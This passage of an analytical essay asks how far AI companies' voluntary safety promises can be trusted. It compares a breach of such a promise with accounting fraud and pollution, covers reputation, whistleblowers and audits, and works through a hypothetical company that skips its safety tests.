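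| | Accounting fraud | Pollution | Unchecked AI safety promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Investors | Mostly neighbours | Mostly the public, sometimes customers |
| How soon | Usually within a few years | Sometimes decades later | Perhaps never, perhaps suddenly |
| Who holds the evidence | The company and its auditor | Mostly the company | The company and any evaluators it invites in |
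| Cost of exposure | Reputational loss several times the legal penalties | Roughly the legal penalties | Often no legal penalty; reputational loss unknown |

Shapira and Zingales conclude from the DuPont case that reputation deters companies from causing harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and only probable. Most breaches of a safety promise risk the second kind of harm. If a company skips a test of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, most likely nothing will happen, so there will be no victim to complain or sue, even though the public ran a small risk of a terrible outcome.

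Delay also protected the people who made DuPont's decisions. By the time news about PFOA came out, the managers of the 1980s had died or retired, or were not named in the press. AI is moving much faster, so AI executives might still be in their jobs when they face the consequences of a bad decision.

DuPont also controlled most of the evidence. One of its lawyers held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA, and executives who received a 1994 memo on the chemical's effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding. AI companies have similar control over what outsiders learn about their models, though the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI reduce that control.

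Accounting fraud is the better comparison when an AI company deceives its investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its Nasdaq listing in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *The LLM Public Offering* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2026) explains that a company selling shares to the public must disclose whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors who learned that a company had lied about a safety test would have reason to doubt its other claims.

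Pollution is a closer comparison for most other unchecked promises. Even that comparison may be too optimistic, because a polluter's victims can often sue, while breaking a voluntary promise may give nobody a legal claim. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that existing law already covers many misuses of AI. For example, when a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting, the American communications regulator could rely on a 1991 law on telephone calls. But that law applied to the person making the calls, and it is much less clear that existing law would punish a developer for skipping a test.

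### Companies can change their promises openly

An AI company can rewrite its own safety policy but not the law against fraud. It therefore has less need to break the policy in secret, and rates of corporate fraud or bribery may overstate how often AI companies do that.

Anthropic's promise to pause is the obvious example. GovAI notes that it always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic relax its precautions if a competitor without equivalent precautions was about to reach the same level of danger. GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and it prefers an honest revision to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

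That is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it is also a reason to put less weight on promises. Openness lets governments and customers respond. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. Competitors will probably be racing ahead whenever a pause is most needed, so his argument applies to almost any promise that would slow a company down.

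When the first companies signed the White House commitments, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear how much force the commitments would have without new laws. Some laws have since passed, but Gallagher objects that they still leave it to the companies to decide what to promise and to check whether they comply. The objection is fair for California and New York, but less so for the European Union, where the Commission can examine models itself.

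### Would staff expose a breach?

Journalists, researchers and rivals watch the few leading AI companies closely, and some of the companies' employees speak out. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Misconduct is probably more likely to be exposed at these companies than at a company paying bribes abroad, at least when it involves decisions that many employees know about.

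But some of those employees don't think outsiders should rely on this. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports that current and former staff of leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called for stronger whistleblower protections.

A company can also act recklessly without having reckless employees. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes several ways this could happen. The company might hire people who think the risks are low or replace those who object. It might also spread the relevant facts across teams that rarely talk to each other, so nobody sees the whole danger. The essay presents these as possibilities, not findings about real companies.

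An OpenAI employee who replied to the essay partly agreed. The employee called selective hiring "very real", since many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join and others leave because they feel sidelined. But the employee doubted that keeping teams apart had mattered much so far. The employee knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on worries about extinction, and said the circumstances were complicated.

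The separation of information within DuPont did matter. The memo recording the 1984 meeting left out key facts about PFOA and reported a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. This kind of ignorance can arise without anyone planning it, because teams in large companies often don't talk to each other.

If worried employees leave, an AI company loses the people most likely to notice a breach and report it. Those who stay often own shares, so exposing a scandal could cost them a lot of money.

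### Would a company protect itself from accidents?

A serious accident would be very expensive for an AI company. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the market briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% fall in its shares would wipe out more than $20 billion.

Customers add to this incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on a developer's AI and bear some of the cost when it fails. These businesses will pay more for a safer AI, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. Competition among them generally makes the developer invest more. But the result is theoretical, and it concerns competition among the developer's customers, not a race between developers.

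Self-interest best protects against failures that customers would notice. According to the OpenAI employee, safety research gets much more support inside the company if it improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current model. Support is harder to get for research on more distant dangers.

Self-interest gives companies the least protection against causing the largest disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a guaranteed loss of 20% of its market share. If the company cares only about money, it chooses to risk destroying the world, because that costs it 10% of its value on average, while losing the market share costs it roughly 20%. The example is deliberately unrealistic, but any company that could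 cause more harm than it could pay for faces a milder version of the same problem.

### Do the founders' intentions matter?

The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* accepts that Dario Amodei sincerely wants to avoid AI's dangers, but argues that this makes no difference because investors will sack any chief executive who is too cautious. It claims that when profit conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time".

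AI companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks when nothing obliged it to. But good intentions and a good reputation are weak guarantees. DuPont was known for thinking long term, and its chief executives were seen as environmental visionaries while its plant was releasing PFOA.

Sincere concern can even be a reason to break a promise. Founders who think their rivals are more reckless may conclude that staying ahead is the responsible thing to do. Another reader of the LessWrong essay argued that this belief is at least as important as pressure on reluctant employees. The reader found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think theirs is the one that would use power best, which can't be true of all of them.

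### Old data and new competition

Most research on corporate misconduct covers listed American companies, so it may apply less well to Chinese developers and to companies that remain private. It is more relevant to AI companies than it once was, because more of them are now listed. Google and Meta have been listed for years, Anthropic and SpaceX joined them in 2026, and OpenAI was preparing to follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

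Competition may also make cutting corners more profitable than it was for the companies in the older studies. In September 2026, shortly before its share sale, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its new models would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Axios contrasts this with OpenAI's warning that its own safeguards might block legitimate work.

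Anthropic's change may be an improvement, because a filter is better if it stops fewer harmless questions. But a weaker filter would also stop fewer questions and please the same customers, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had improved its filter or weakened it.

### A hypothetical delayed release

Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and has annual revenue of $30 billion. It has promised to finish certain safety tests before releasing any model. The tests on its newest model need two more months, and releasing the model now would add $1 billion in profit. These figures are invented.

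If the company skips the tests and says nothing, the break-even probability is $1 billion divided by what it would lose if the breach came out:

| What exposure costs the company | Amount | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | None; skipping always pays |
| The maximum Californian fine for one violation | $1 million | Above 100% |
| The maximum European fine | $900 million | Above 100% |
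| 2.3% of its value, the average reputational loss when British companies had harmed customers or investors | $11.5 billion | 8.7% |
| 25% of its value, the reputational loss in serious American accounting frauds | $125 billion | 0.8% |

Whether skipping the tests is profitable therefore depends on which kind of misconduct customers and investors treat it like. If they react as they usually do to pollution, the company profits even if it is certain to be caught. If they react as they do to accounting fraud, a 1% chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

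Better detection can make up for smaller penalties. If the chance of being caught were 6.4%, the share of suspected bribers that the authorities caught, the penalty would have to be $15.6 billion to cancel out the $1 billion gain. If the chance were one in three, $3 billion would be enough. If inspectors caught nine breaches in ten, $1.1 billion would be enough. The $15.6 billion penalty is more than half of the company's annual revenue, while the $1.1 billion penalty is less than 4% of it and only slightly above the European maximum.

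Raising the chance of detection also avoids a side effect of heavy penalties. Shapira and Zingales warn that such penalties can give companies more reason to hide evidence. To reduce that incentive, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that a company could receive a lower penalty if it finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it promptly and fixes it, except in some serious or bad-faith cases.

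A column in Fortune (2026) expresses hope that a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, would make independent checks of AI as normal as financial audits. Financial audits are a less reassuring model than they sound, because auditors exposed few of the known accounting frauds.

The company's third option is to announce that it is changing its promise. Suppose the bad publicity would cost it 0.1% of its value, or $500 million. It would still be $500 million better off than if it had waited. Skipping the tests secretly, with a 5% chance of losing $11.5 billion, would leave it only $425 million better off on average, but with a 1% chance of being caught, that figure would rise to $885 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore rewrite the promises that outsiders can check reasonably well and secretly break those that are harder to check.

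The example so far leaves out the danger that the tests were meant to prevent. Suppose skipping them adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company and do $50 trillion of harm to everyone else. The company's average loss from the disaster is $500 million, half of what it gains by releasing early. The average harm to other people is $50 billion, or 50 times the gain. If the added risk were above 0.2%, the company would have a selfish reason to wait, but only if its executives knew how large the risk was, and they would be skipping the tests that might have revealed it.

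### How much to trust each kind of promise

A promise to publish a document by a certain date is the easiest to trust, because anyone can see whether the company has kept it. A clean record on such promises means a lot. If the date passes without a document or an explanation, the best guess is that the company had a problem it didn't want to report.

Some promises also serve the company's own interests, such as promises to protect its models from theft or to prevent failures that would drive customers away. These deserve some trust even without outside checks. But the company has reason to spend only as much as its own potential losses justify, which may not be enough to protect the public.

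Expensive promises about what happens inside the company deserve the least trust, such as giving safety research a fixed share of computing power or waiting two weeks before using a new model for research. A clean record is almost no evidence that a company will keep them. The best evidence is what the company did when an earlier promise was expensive to keep, so a single estimate for the whole industry would be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that companies already differ widely in how much they can show publicly.

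A company's promise to stop at some future level of danger is best read as a statement of its current intentions. The main risk is that the company will openly revise the promise before reaching that level. Evaluators working inside the company could discover a secret breach, but they couldn't stop the company from changing the promise.
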